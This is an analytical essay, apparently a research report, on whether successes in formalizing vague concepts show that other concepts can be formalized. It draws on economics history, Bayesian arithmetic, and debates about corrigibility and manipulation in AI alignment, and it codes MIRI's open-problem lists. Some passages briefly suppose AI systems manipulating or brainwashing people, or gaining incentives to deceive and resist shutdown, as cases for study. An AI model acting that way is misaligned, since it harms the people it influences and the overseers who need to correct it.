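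### An idea that economists forgot

Economics provides a longer test, because a sensible idea there went without a formal model for more than forty years. Krugman describes its history in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined a country that moves 20,000 unemployed workers from the land into a new shoe factory. The workers earn more than before but spend little of the money on shoes, so the factory probably makes a loss. If many industries expand together, their workers buy one another's products and all the factories can be profitable. This argument for coordinated investment is known as the Big Push. Krugman treats it as the clearest case of what he calls high development theory, which influenced economists and governments for about 15 years.

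The argument depends on economies of scale, meaning that a large factory can make each unit more cheaply than a small one. Without them, the owner could start with a small factory that suits the existing market. But until about 1975, economists could formally model a whole economy only if it was perfectly competitive, with firms too small to influence prices. Economies of scale don't fit such a model. If a factory has a large fixed cost and a constant cost per unit, perfect competition drives the price down to the cost of one more unit, which leaves nothing to pay the fixed cost. In practice a few large firms would survive, and economists had no general theory of how large rivals set their prices.

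The development theorists were capable mathematicians. Albert Hirschman had contributed to the formal theory of devaluation. J. M. Fleming helped create a standard model of exchange rates, and his 1955 paper on development came close to a full model. Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal eventually rejected the demand for formal models on principle. Krugman thinks this was an understandable mistake.

Meanwhile, the profession's standards rose. Krugman imagines an economist in the 1960s reading a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's. The economist would ask why not build a smaller factory. If the answer was economies of scale, that meant imperfect competition, which nobody could model, so the economist would conclude that the paper made no sense. Krugman thinks no journal would have published it after 1970. When he was a student in that decade, the ideas of high development theory had come to seem "not so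 much wrong as meaningless".

Arthur Lewis's theory of development, like the Big Push, described a traditional sector with plenty of cheap labour, but it left out economies of scale, so theorists could model it with the tools they had. It inspired a huge literature, even though the evidence for surplus labour was weak and Krugman finds the idea of self-reinforcing growth more interesting. Someone who judged development economics by its successful models in 1970 would have learned a lot about Lewis's theory but very little about the Big Push.

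In the 1970s economists who studied individual industries found simplifying assumptions that made imperfect competition manageable. Others used these assumptions to study trade, growth and finally development. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal model of the Big Push in 1989.

### The Big Push in numbers

Krugman's simplified version of their model has only one resource, labour. Suppose there are 100 workers for each good. With traditional methods, each worker makes one unit and earns 1, and the good sells for 1. For each good, one entrepreneur can also use a modern method, which needs 20 workers to run the factory at all and half a worker for each unit. Making Q units therefore takes

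20 + 0.5Q

workers. Modern workers have to be paid more, say 1.5. The entrepreneur can't charge more than 1, because traditional producers would undercut her. Everyone spends their whole income, divided equally among the goods.

If one entrepreneur modernizes alone, she still sells about 100 units and takes in 100. She needs 20 + 50 = 70 workers, whose wages total 105, so she loses 5. If everyone modernizes together, the 100 workers in each industry make (100 − 20)/0.5 = 160 units. Each firm takes in 160, pays 150 in wages and earns 10. So no entrepreneur will modernize first, although all would gain if they modernized together.

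An entrepreneur breaks even when she sells 120 units, since 20 + 60 = 80 workers cost exactly 120. The model also shows how big the push has to be. Let k be the share of industries that modernize, and y the number of units of each good that people buy. There are 100 workers for each good, so

k(20 + 0.5y) + (1 − k)y = 100, and therefore y = (100 − 20k)/(1 − 0.5k).

Sales reach 120 when k = 1/2. If fewer than half of the industries modernize, the modern firms all lose money.

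The result depends heavily on how much more modern workers earn.

| Modern wage (traditional wage = 1) | Profit if one firm modernizes | Profit per firm if all modernize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2 | 20 | Firms modernize without help |
| 1.5 | −5 | 10 | Firms modernize only together |
| 1.7 | −19 | −10 | Firms don't modernize |

With these numbers, the country can be stuck only if the modern wage is between about 1.43 and 1.6. Krugman points out that verbal accounts made the Big Push sound as though it had to be true, whereas the model shows that it might be true and what to measure to find out.

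The model also cleared up misunderstandings. Many economists had thought the Big Push was nonsense because rational firms would adopt a better technology on their own. People outside economics tended to assume that poverty traps needed a complicated explanation involving culture, short-sighted investors or bad capital markets. In the model, the trap occurs even though everyone is rational and fully informed. As the forum commenter would expect, people had been confused about an idea that nobody had formalized. But much of the confusion was on the readers' side, and it would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of a model that the idea was incoherent.

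Krugman writes that economists in the 1950s lacked the necessary tricks, even though he also says the model looks simple enough for someone to have written it in 1955. The crucial step is to assume that traditional producers limit what a modern firm can charge, which removes the need for a general theory of how large firms set prices. The model uses no advanced mathematics, so an economist in 1955 could have followed it, but might not have thought of making such a crude assumption or expected colleagues to accept it. Tractability therefore depends on which simplifications a profession will accept as well as on its mathematics.

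### Maps of Africa and a pan of water

Krugman compares this history with European maps of Africa. In the fifteenth century, mapmakers relied on travellers' reports to draw Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also regions where people had mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers demanded better evidence. They drew the coast more and more accurately but removed places that no reliable observer had visited, so real cities and rivers disappeared from the interior along with the imaginary people. Explorers had filled in the interior by the end of the nineteenth century.

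He still thinks economists were basically right to insist on models. He argues that everyone reasons with simplified pictures of the world, and that writers who claim to do without models rely on unexamined metaphors. A crude model can also show which causes are essential. The meteorologist Dave Fultz put a pan of water on a slowly rotating turntable and heated its rim. The water formed patterns that resembled the trade winds, storm systems and the jet stream. The pan had no oceans or mountains, so the basic pattern of the weather evidently doesn't depend on them.

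Krugman also admits that economists create blind spots by emphasizing what they can model. He concludes that a "temporary evolution of ignorance may be the price of progress". He advises model-builders to look for good ideas among people who don't write models, but says he can't think of any.

That remark shows how hard it is to find a blind spot from inside a field. Krugman's word "temporary" is also doubtful, because all his examples are of knowledge that people recovered. Meteorologists, for instance, had long ignored folk wisdom about clouds until Norwegian scientists showed in 1919 that cloud shapes help to predict storms. If economists had never found a model of the Big Push, Krugman would probably have had no story to tell about it. MIRI's examples of Faraday and Archimedes also leave out failures.

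The economists' case also suggests a change to the third step of the selection argument, because researchers can stop treating an unformalized idea as part of their field's knowledge even when it is written down and still available to read. Rosenstein-Rodan's paper and Hirschman's book were in libraries the whole time, but economists had learned to look for a model, and when they didn't find one they couldn't see what the idea was.

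### Why a field might prefer hard work to important work

In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argues that economics still rewards "hard" research and penalizes "soft" research, so economists ignore important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. Hard research, roughly, favors mathematics over verbal argument and numbers over qualitative evidence.

He gives three reasons for the bias. The first is status, since economists are proud of being more rigorous than other social scientists. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) cites a survey from the early 2000s in which 77% of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics was the most scientific social science. The second is that people who want a job or a promotion have to show how able they are, and a technically demanding paper does that better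 than a simple one on an important subject. The third is selection into the profession. If economics rewards hardness, it attracts people who like it, and they later decide whom to hire and what to publish.

*What's Worth Knowing?* (Andre and Falk, 2025), a survey of more than 10,000 economists, supports the part about evaluation. Most respondents thought economics should become more relevant to policy, more multidisciplinary and more disruptive, but they greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed. They also pursued projects they expected their colleagues to reward. A profession can therefore keep producing work that most of its members want less of, because they misjudge what their colleagues want.

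Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, apply Akerlof's argument to research on the very long-term future, including catastrophic risks from AI. They describe how theorists look for mechanisms that hold under the broadest possible conditions, which discourages work on a mechanism that matters a great deal in one setting, such as how China regulates AI research. Noy and Noy think economists could contribute much more to such questions if their norms were looser.

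But they also concede that the norms exist for good reasons and have many positive effects, and object only to how rigidly economists apply them. This concession matters because verbal arguments can hide mistakes that mathematics would expose. Without the model, for example, it would have been hard to see that a slightly lower modern wage makes the Big Push unnecessary.

Another objection is that "hard" can mean both rigorous and difficult, and an argument can be rigorous without being difficult. The simplified model of the Big Push is an example. Rigour makes an argument easier to check, while difficulty makes it harder to read and mainly shows how clever or industrious its author is. A field that rewarded rigour but not difficulty would still have trouble with ideas that nobody can model, but it might accept a simple model sooner once somebody found one.

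Alignment research has some of the same pressures. Shimi said MIRI's work had led many people, including himself, to believe they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all. He thought this was wrong, because most of the field's big insights had come from less formal reasoning. But alignment researchers can post an informal argument on a forum and find readers the same day, whereas careers in the profession Noy and Noy describe depend on five leading journals. An idea like corrigibility is therefore less likely to become incomprehensible while it lacks a formal definition.

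Academic publishing has also filtered alignment research, but it has not always favoured mathematical work. "Logical Inductors" presents MIRI's mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. In his 2021 post, Shimi quoted another researcher's remark that such work was very hard to publish at machine learning conferences. The conferences were becoming more welcoming to safety research, but Shimi thought this helped only applied research, which fits into machine learning, usually involves experiments and uses skills that universities teach. By then applied research had far more people and prestige, while conceptual research depended on the few newcomers who had spent long enough on the Alignment Forum to follow it.

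## What a run of successes shows about the remaining concepts

According to step 4 of the selection argument, theorists would have successes to show whether or not informal concepts are generally clear. Step 5 is the conclusion that a run of successes is weak evidence that they are clear. We can test both claims with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds someone gave two hypotheses beforehand by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

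Suppose that either 80% or 40% of informal concepts are clear, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely. Theorists then announce ten successful formalizations. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented, since nobody has measured how many informal concepts are clear, but they illustrate how much any conclusion about the remaining concepts depends on how the ten were chosen.

### Ten successes

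In the most favourable case, theorists pick ten concepts at random and succeed in formalizing a concept exactly when it is clear. If 80% of concepts are clear, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, compared with 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 if 40% are clear. The likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability of the 80% hypothesis rises to 99.9%.

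Now suppose the theorists picked ten concepts that looked tractable. They might succeed 95% of the time if most concepts are clear and still succeed 85% of the time if most are muddled, because even a muddled field contains some good candidates. The likelihood ratio for ten successes then falls to (0.95/0.85)¹⁰ ≈ 3, which raises the probability that most concepts are clear from 50% to only 75%.

Success rates like these can come from picking tractable concepts or from substituting easier versions of hard ones. To compare the two effects, suppose theorists are five times as likely to pick any given clear concept as any given muddled one. Separately, suppose they find an easier version of half the muddled concepts they try, and readers count each easier version as a success.

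| How the ten successes arose | Success rate if 80% are clear | Success rate if 40% are clear | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no substitution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Random draw, with substitution | 0.90 | 0.70 | 12 | 93% |
| Picking clear concepts, no substitution | 0.95 | 0.77 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Picking clear concepts, with substitution | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 73% |

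Either habit alone removes about 99% of the original ratio. But a ratio of 3 is still above 1, and it grows with the length of the run. Fifty independent successes at rates of 95% and 85% would give a ratio of about 260. If theorists got all fifty by applying utility functions to closely related ideas, the attempts would succeed or fail together, and the successes would count for much less.

### Failures that nobody reports

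These calculations also assume that theorists would have reported a failure. If someone instead lists ten successes without giving the number of attempts, the evidence may be much weaker. For random draws without substitution, ten successes from ten attempts gave a ratio of 1,024. If there were really 12 attempts, the ratio for at least ten successes is about 200, and with 20 attempts it is about 4. With 50, at least ten successes are almost certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is about 1 and the list is almost no evidence. A longer list doesn't help if there were enough attempts to fill it under either hypothesis.

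Someone who knows the number of attempts can learn a lot more. A failure has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, so each failure divides the odds in favour of the first by three. Ten successes and six failures give a likelihood ratio of 1,024/729 ≈ 1.4. A seventh failure lowers it to about 0.5, which favours the hypothesis that most concepts are muddled. Ten successes in 20 attempts would favour that hypothesis by 58 to 1.

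One reported failure from a random draw would therefore cancel all ten successes that theorists got by picking tractable concepts. A failure would be weaker evidence if theorists often fail because the mathematics doesn't exist yet. Suppose the right tools exist for only half of all concepts, whether or not the concepts are clear. Success rates then fall to 0.4 and 0.2, so a success still doubles the odds, but failure rates rise to 0.6 and 0.8, so a failure lowers the odds by only a quarter.

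How far step 4 holds therefore depends mostly on how many failures go unreported. If theorists report every attempt, successes with concepts picked for tractability still slightly favour the view that concepts are generally clear. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 only when there are enough unreported attempts to produce the successes under either hypothesis.

### Knowing the rule

The same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how its contents were selected. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. He flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever the results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, giving 8 to 1. If he reports all the heads and only the heads,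 the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16.

Yudkowsky also considers a speaker who makes an announcement only if the ten flips make a heads bias more than 98% probable. Seven heads and three tails give odds of only 16 to 1, or 94%, so an announcement implies at least eight heads and odds of at least 64 to 1. A filter can therefore make evidence stronger. A journal would be applying this kind of filter if it accepted a formalization only after critics had tried for a year to break it and failed.

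In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack Davis points out that selective reporting never misleads a listener who knows how the reports are selected and reasons correctly, but it can badly mislead one who is wrong about the selection. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time still produces about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a truthful but selective reporter to persuade a trusting listener that it favours tails. Asking more people helps if one reporter is biased, but not if many honest people filter their reports in the same way. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". By that standard, MIRI helped readers by stating in writing that it would work only on tractable problems, because they can allow for that selection.

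Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome evidence because someone filtered it. A sceptic who dismisses every new definition as a selection effect makes this mistake, because a definition is still evidence about the concept it defines.

### The concept that someone formalized

Whether a formalized concept was clear is a separate question from whether the others are. Suppose theorists produce a formalization for 30% of clear concepts and 10% of muddled ones. A formalization is then three times as probable if the concept is clear, and even odds become

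0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

If checks on hard cases reject nine out of ten formalizations of muddled concepts, the share of muddled concepts that end up with an accepted formalization falls from 10% to 1%. A concept that had even odds of being sound, and whose formalization passes the checks, then has a 0.30/0.31, or about 97%, chance of being sound. If the checks reject only half of the bad formalizations, that chance is about 86%.

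Picking tractable concepts doesn't weaken the inference that a formalized concept was clear, and it strengthens the inference to the extent that tractability depends on clarity. If theorists ignore nine tenths of all concepts for reasons unrelated to clarity, the rates at which clear and muddled concepts get formalized fall to 3% and 1%, and the probability that a formalized concept was clear stays at 75%. If theorists are also five times as likely to attempt a clear concept as a muddled one, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 15 and the probability rises to 94%.

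When theorists favor clear concepts, the ones they leave behind are less likely to be clear than average. For example, theorists might choose half of the clear concepts and a tenth of the muddled ones from a pool of 1,000. If 800 are clear, they choose 400 clear and 20 muddled concepts, and 69% of the remaining 580 are clear. If only 400 are clear, they choose 200 clear and 60 muddled concepts, and 27% of the remaining 740 are clear. If these two cases are equally likely, a leftover concept has a 48% chance of being clear before anyone sees a result. Ten successes among the chosen concepts raise that chance to about 65%, assuming theorists didn't substitute other concepts or hide failures. Someone who mistook the ten for a random sample would estimate 80%.

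Substitution does weaken the inference from a formalization to the clarity of that particular concept. If theorists can find a presentable easier version of 30% of muddled concepts too, a formalization is no evidence of clarity until it passes a test that a bad definition would probably fail. Max Harms's flawed measure of corrigibility survived for over a year, but this was weak evidence in its favour because few readers had checked the mathematics closely.

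### Wentworth's case for true names

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth gives what he considers good reasons to expect robust definitions of concepts that nobody has formalized yet. He begins with a deliberately naive plan to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI system to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad things as good, and the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only during training. Either error might be harmless until a powerful system optimizes for the wrong thing. In one story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel.

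Wentworth calls it "basically wrong" to conclude from such cases, as many people do, that every measure is an imperfect proxy that will break under enough pressure. His main counterexample is mutual information, which withstands an adversary who can get around zero correlation. He calls such a definition a true name, meaning a formalization that stays adequate when a capable system searches for ways to exploit it.

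People sometimes succeed without a mathematical theory. Competitive markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had a theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone proved it. But people also got markets and encryption disastrously wrong, because without the theory they couldn't tell which parts mattered.

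Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name is to show, mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect. Someone in 1665 could have measured force by how far it stretched a spring. People trust the modern notion of force in new situations largely because many experiments have shown that it equals mass times acceleration, which can be measured separately. The 97% calculation would apply to a definition that passed a test like this.

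One critic objected that engineers can never confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two unrelated fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information in that sample is 0.918 bits. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about measures that fail in new situations, and that small errors everywhere do little harm. Let u be what we want and v a proxy that is never more than ε away from it. If x̂ is the best option according to v and x* is the best according to u, then

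u(x̂) ≥ v(x̂) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε,

so optimizing the proxy costs at most 2ε, however hard anyone optimizes. This answers the worry about precision, though someone still has to show that the proxy stays within ε everywhere.

Another critic described a leak that the engineers could miss even with the right definition. Suppose the secret key and the device's electricity use are independent random bits, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when they differ. The radio signal then has zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who also reads the electricity meter can work out the key. Measuring the mutual information between the key and both signals together would reveal the leak, but the engineers still have to know everything the adversary can observe to include the right signals.

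### A sample or a list of survivors

Commenters also asked why one good example should make anyone expect others, and Wentworth replied with more than twenty concepts that he said were once vague intuitions. His examples from physics included temperature, heat, force, pressure, mass, charge, current and "basically anything with standard units and measurement instruments". His examples from mathematics included continuity, probability and causality.

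Wentworth's criterion for physics admits only successes, because a concept gets standard units only after someone has found a robust way to measure it. Wentworth could have compiled the same list even if nine out of ten vague intuitions of the seventeenth century had come to nothing. A fair sample would also include ideas that physicians and chemists of the time took just as seriously, such as the four humours and the spirits that supposedly carried commands along the nerves. For the earlier calculation, Wentworth's list supplies successes but not the number of attempts, and there were many in the history of science.

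Wentworth's examples are enough to refute the claim that every measure breaks under pressure, because a single measure that doesn't break is a counterexample, however he found it. They also show, as Faraday's did, that a vague concept can turn out to have an exact definition. They don't show how often that happens, which we would need to know to predict whether manipulation or human values will turn out to have one. One of the commenters who defended Wentworth's approach conceded that he had not argued that alignment could succeed this way.

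Some of his successes also changed the concept. Thermometer readings don't always match how hot bathwater feels to people, and physicists now separate heat from temperature. One commenter expected such changes to be common in alignment. The naive idea of a group's collective values conflicts with impossibility theorems, such as Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The commenter thought people could still find robust definitions of similar concepts, but would do better to give those concepts new names. Counting these definitions as successes for the original concept would be a kind of substitution.

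Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay on the mathematical study of agents, compares that study to the theory of computation, and it drew a similar dispute in the comments. A critic observed that people hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful, and never about the much larger amount that didn't. The critic added that computation may be an unusually favorable case, and that the comparison assumes agency also formalizes well. Another commenter answered that most experiments fail too, and that first-principles thinking has produced Turing machines and information theory. That is a fair reason to keep trying, since a few very valuable successes can make up for many failures, but it doesn't make any particular concept more likely to be one of those successes.

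### What would count as evidence of messiness

The most persistent objection to Wentworth concerned human values. One critic argued that values are messy, and so is the way we would point an AI system toward them, because people treat some of their intuitions as real values and others as biases without any consistent rule. Another thought the difficulty was partly about what ought to happen, which a more accurate description of people can't settle. Choosing whether a system should follow someone's present preferences or aim for whatever they will approve of in hindsight is itself a value judgement. Present preferences may contradict each other, and a system that aims for later approval can succeed by brainwashing the person.

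Wentworth replied that people confuse messiness in their understanding with messiness in the world. What makes a nail valuable is complicated, but a competitive market with reputations leads manufacturers to make valuable nails, and economists can describe that arrangement in clean mathematics. The critic countered that the arrangement works only within limits and fails if the factory owner is clever enough. Wentworth said that the theory identifies those limits. This is a good answer for nails but a weaker one to the normative objection, because a nail buyer already knows roughly what she wants nails to do.

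He also said he would change his mind if many capable people with strong incentives looked for a clean definition and failed, because that would be evidence of real messiness. He thinks such evidence is usually weak at present, because few people have the skill. When things that looked hopelessly messy keep turning out to be simple, that is evidence against messiness.

Bayes' rule allows successes to count for more than failures, though one commenter complained that this makes the view hard to refute, since Wentworth can blame any failure on people looking in the wrong way. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds for 10% of concepts that have a clean definition, and appears to succeed for 1% of those that don't. One success multiplies the odds of a clean definition by 10. One failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 failures to cancel a success. Wentworth can reasonably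 give little weight to a single failure, but someone has to keep count of the failures, and theorists mostly don't publish them.

### The example from biology

Wentworth's best evidence that apparently messy systems can turn out to be understandable comes from systems biology, the study of how a cell's parts work together. As a student, he argued with his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was inherently messy. His *Book Review* (2019) of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits describes a biologist who evolved an electronic circuit by random mutation and selection and showed it to an engineer. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it to be understandable. The biologist thought the same was true of organisms, and Wentworth used to agree.

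Alon's book changed his mind. It analyses a network of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, with 424 nodes and 519 connections through which genes switch each other on or off. The network has 40 nodes that regulate themselves, while a random network of that size would have about 1.2. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which one gene controls another both directly and through a third, compared with about 1.7 expected by chance. Alon explains what these patterns do, such as how some feed-forward loops filter out brief signals. He also shows that for several tasks only a few designs work reliably, and that cells use those designs.

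In the first comment under the review, a reader made almost the same selection argument. Researchers are more likely to put a mechanism in a textbook if they understand it, so the book may be little evidence about mechanisms nobody understands. Another reader added that biologists have trouble detecting loops and complicated connections, so even the map of the network is biased toward simplicity.

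These objections weaken some of Alon's findings more than others. Wentworth reports that the bacterial network has almost no feedback loops apart from genes that regulate themselves, but the network could easily look that way if the map misses loops. The finding that 40 nodes regulate themselves is less affected. Chance would produce about 1.2 such nodes (519 connections divided by 424 nodes), and still only about 12 if biologists had missed nine tenths of the connections. This comparison covers every known connection in the network, so it is much closer to a sample than the list of physical quantities is.

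Alon's work supports a different conclusion, though. Biologists counted patterns, found some that were far more common than chance would predict, and named them. The feed-forward loop was one of these patterns, not an existing informal concept that Alon made exact. This is good evidence that a system which looks like a mess can contain simple structure, but it doesn't show that an everyday word such as "manipulation" refers to any of that structure. A theorist could find excellent mathematics in human psychology without finding a definition of manipulation there.

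Wentworth called the selection objection natural and said the question comes down to prior expectations. He defended his own by saying he had judged many systems in several fields to be permanently opaque, and had usually turned out to be wrong. This is the closest he comes to offering a sample, because he made the judgements before he knew the results. But he also noted that people can show that a system is understandable by understanding it, and can never be sure that one is opaque, so his judgements of opacity could be refuted but not confirmed. Unless he also counts the systems that are still opaque, his known errors will accumulate over the years even if most of the judgements were right.

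### Whether manipulation has a true name

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes applies Wentworth's idea to the concepts that alignment needs most. He wanted a robust way to distinguish manipulating people from giving them good advice. He currently guesses that neither manipulation nor corrigibility has a true name, or at least not one that would help with alignment.

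Byrnes thinks the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will instead of hers. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes. But her wishes have causes too, and an AI system that understood her well enough could predict how any conversation would change them. The better its model of her, the less sense it could make of the question of whether a choice was really hers.

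He then reviews the existing proposals. One defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions, but a person whom an AI system had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if she pursued them cleverly. Another limits how much the system affects people's goals, but telling people true and important facts can also change their goals.

Wentworth replied with an argument that doesn't rely on past successes. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into parts and giving each part to a component of itself. A component could often do better at its own task by taking over the others, and a mind in which this kept happening wouldn't get much done. Capable minds must therefore have some way to stop their components from manipulating each other, and he suspects there is one natural way. He described the argument as "frustratingly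 non-constructive", since it gives a reason to think a definition exists without providing one.

The selection argument doesn't weaken this reply, which depends on whether its premises are true. Byrnes doubted the first premise because he thinks a person working on a subgoal keeps the larger goal in the back of her mind, so there are no separate components to restrain. Wentworth answered that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Even if he is right about minds, the definition of manipulation might not apply to people. Manipulating a component means diverting it from the task the rest of the system gave it. But people are still working out what they want, and the hard cases of manipulation are about how someone else may influence that process.

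Byrnes's survey of six approaches from the alignment literature also records failures of the kind that Wentworth said would count as evidence of messiness. At the rates assumed earlier, six independent failures would lower the probability of a clean definition from 50% to about 36%. The real effect is probably smaller, because several of the six approaches were attempts to define something other than manipulation.

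## Counting successes against problem lists written in advance

Theorists rarely publish their failures, but they often publish lists of open problems. If a list predates the results, the problems on it that are still open years later are the failures that a list of successes leaves out.

MIRI has published two suitable lists. Soares and Fallenstein (December 2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, described 14 technical problems and one philosophical problem under six topics. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (July 2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described eight topics closer to machine learning, some of which overlap with the first list. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two lists (*New paper*, 2016).

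Six supporting papers accompanied the first problem list, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). One was the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues, so its results don't count as progress since the list.

### Coding the problems

A problem is "formalized as posed" if someone has published a mathematical definition that covers the whole question, along with at least one theorem about that definition. It is "formalized in a narrower version" if the mathematics covers only a special case or drops part of the question. Otherwise it is "not formalized".

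The coding is this report's own, and a question mark means that another careful reader could easily choose a different code. It is based on the two lists, results from earlier sections, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), without a full search of work published since 2016. "Not formalized" therefore means only that these sources contain no formalization, and later work may have formalized some of those problems.

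The first table covers the 2014 list.

| Problem | Question | Main result | Year | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | How should an agent that is part of the world learn about it? | None | – | Not formalized |
| Ontology identification | How can we find what a goal refers to, such as diamonds, in a world model built from other elements? | Theorem on natural latents | 2026 | Narrower ? |
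| Theory of counterfactuals | How can we identify an agent's best available action in any environment? | None | – | Not formalized |
| Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if an algorithm gave another output? | None | – | Not formalized |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate a probability distribution over complete logical theories? | Logical induction | 2016 | As posed |
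| Logical priors | Which starting probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory and possible to approximate? | Logical induction | 2016 | As posed ? |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about agents smarter than itself? | Logical inductors' trust in their own later probabilities | 2016 | Narrower ? |
| Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust others that reason as it does, without paradox? | Logical inductors' trust that their axioms are consistent | 2016 | Narrower ? |
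| Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects the fact that an agent may be dangerously flawed? | Nayebi's off-switch theorems | 2026 | Narrower |
| Utility indifference | Can an agent change goals on demand without causing or preventing the change? | Interruptible agents | 2016 | Narrower |
| Domesticity | How can we give an agent an incentive to have little impact? | Penalty for departing from the results of doing nothing | 2015 | Narrower |
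| Multi-level world-models | How can a system build layered models of the world from sense data? | None | – | Not formalized |
| Ambiguity identification | How can a system spot what its training data leave open? | KWIK learning | 2008 | Narrower |
| Operator modelling | How can a system model a person accurately enough to extract her preferences? | Preference learning as a cooperative game | 2016 | Narrower ? |
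| Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? | – | – | Not coded (philosophical) |

The second table covers the 2016 list.

| Topic | Question | Main result | Year | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data don't settle a case? | KWIK learning | 2008 | Narrower |
| Robust human imitation | What score rises whenever a system imitates a person better? | Training against a critic that tries to tell the two apart | 2014 | Narrower ? |
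| Informed oversight | How can a system help its overseer judge its actions? | None | – | Not formalized |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system pursue goals about the world instead of its sensors? | Agents that treat reward as evidence about the goal | 2016 | Narrower |
| Conservative concepts | How can a system learn concepts that exclude strange edge cases? | None | – | Not formalized |
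| Impact measures | What penalty discourages only unwanted side effects? | Penalty for departing from the results of doing nothing | 2015 | Narrower |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has done well enough? | Random choice among the top-ranked actions | 2015 | Narrower |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can we remove default incentives to deceive people or compete for resources? | Nayebi's off-switch theorems | 2026 | Narrower |

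Ambiguity identification provides an example of a narrower version. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet pictures all came from sunny days and the American ones from cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. In KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", a program keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and asks a person whenever the hypotheses disagree. Such a program would ask about an American tank in bright sunshine. But researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the useful guarantees require one hypothesis in the set to be correct.

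It was unclear what a definition of conservative concepts should capture. Suppose a system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a new screwdriver. If its concept is too simple, it may make a tiny one that technically qualifies. If its concept is too strict, only the original 10,000 qualify and it can't make a new one. Taylor and colleagues wanted a concept between these extremes, but weren't sure that the intuition corresponded to a natural kind.

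Of the 22 coded problems, theorists have formalized 2 as posed and 14 in a narrower, easier version, and have not formalized the other 6. Counting every formalization as a success gives a success rate of 73%, while counting only the problems formalized as posed gives 9%. Most of the apparent success therefore depends on how we treat the narrower versions, as we would expect from the second step of the selection argument.

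The count also overstates the number of separate successes. Both problems formalized as posed rest on *Logical Induction*, and so do two of the narrower entries. In the second list, five of the six narrower results are older than the list. Taylor and colleagues knew about them and still considered the problems open.

### The clearest success: logical uncertainty

Suppose you know which program a computer is running but haven't worked out what it will print. For example, it might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. You could resolve your uncertainty by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

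Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good had recognized the difficulty by 1950. Later writers proposed relaxing the rule until someone proves the implication, but left open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

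Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.5, means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover publishes a finite batch of results each day. A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

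We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that is consistent with the results published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A market is called a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

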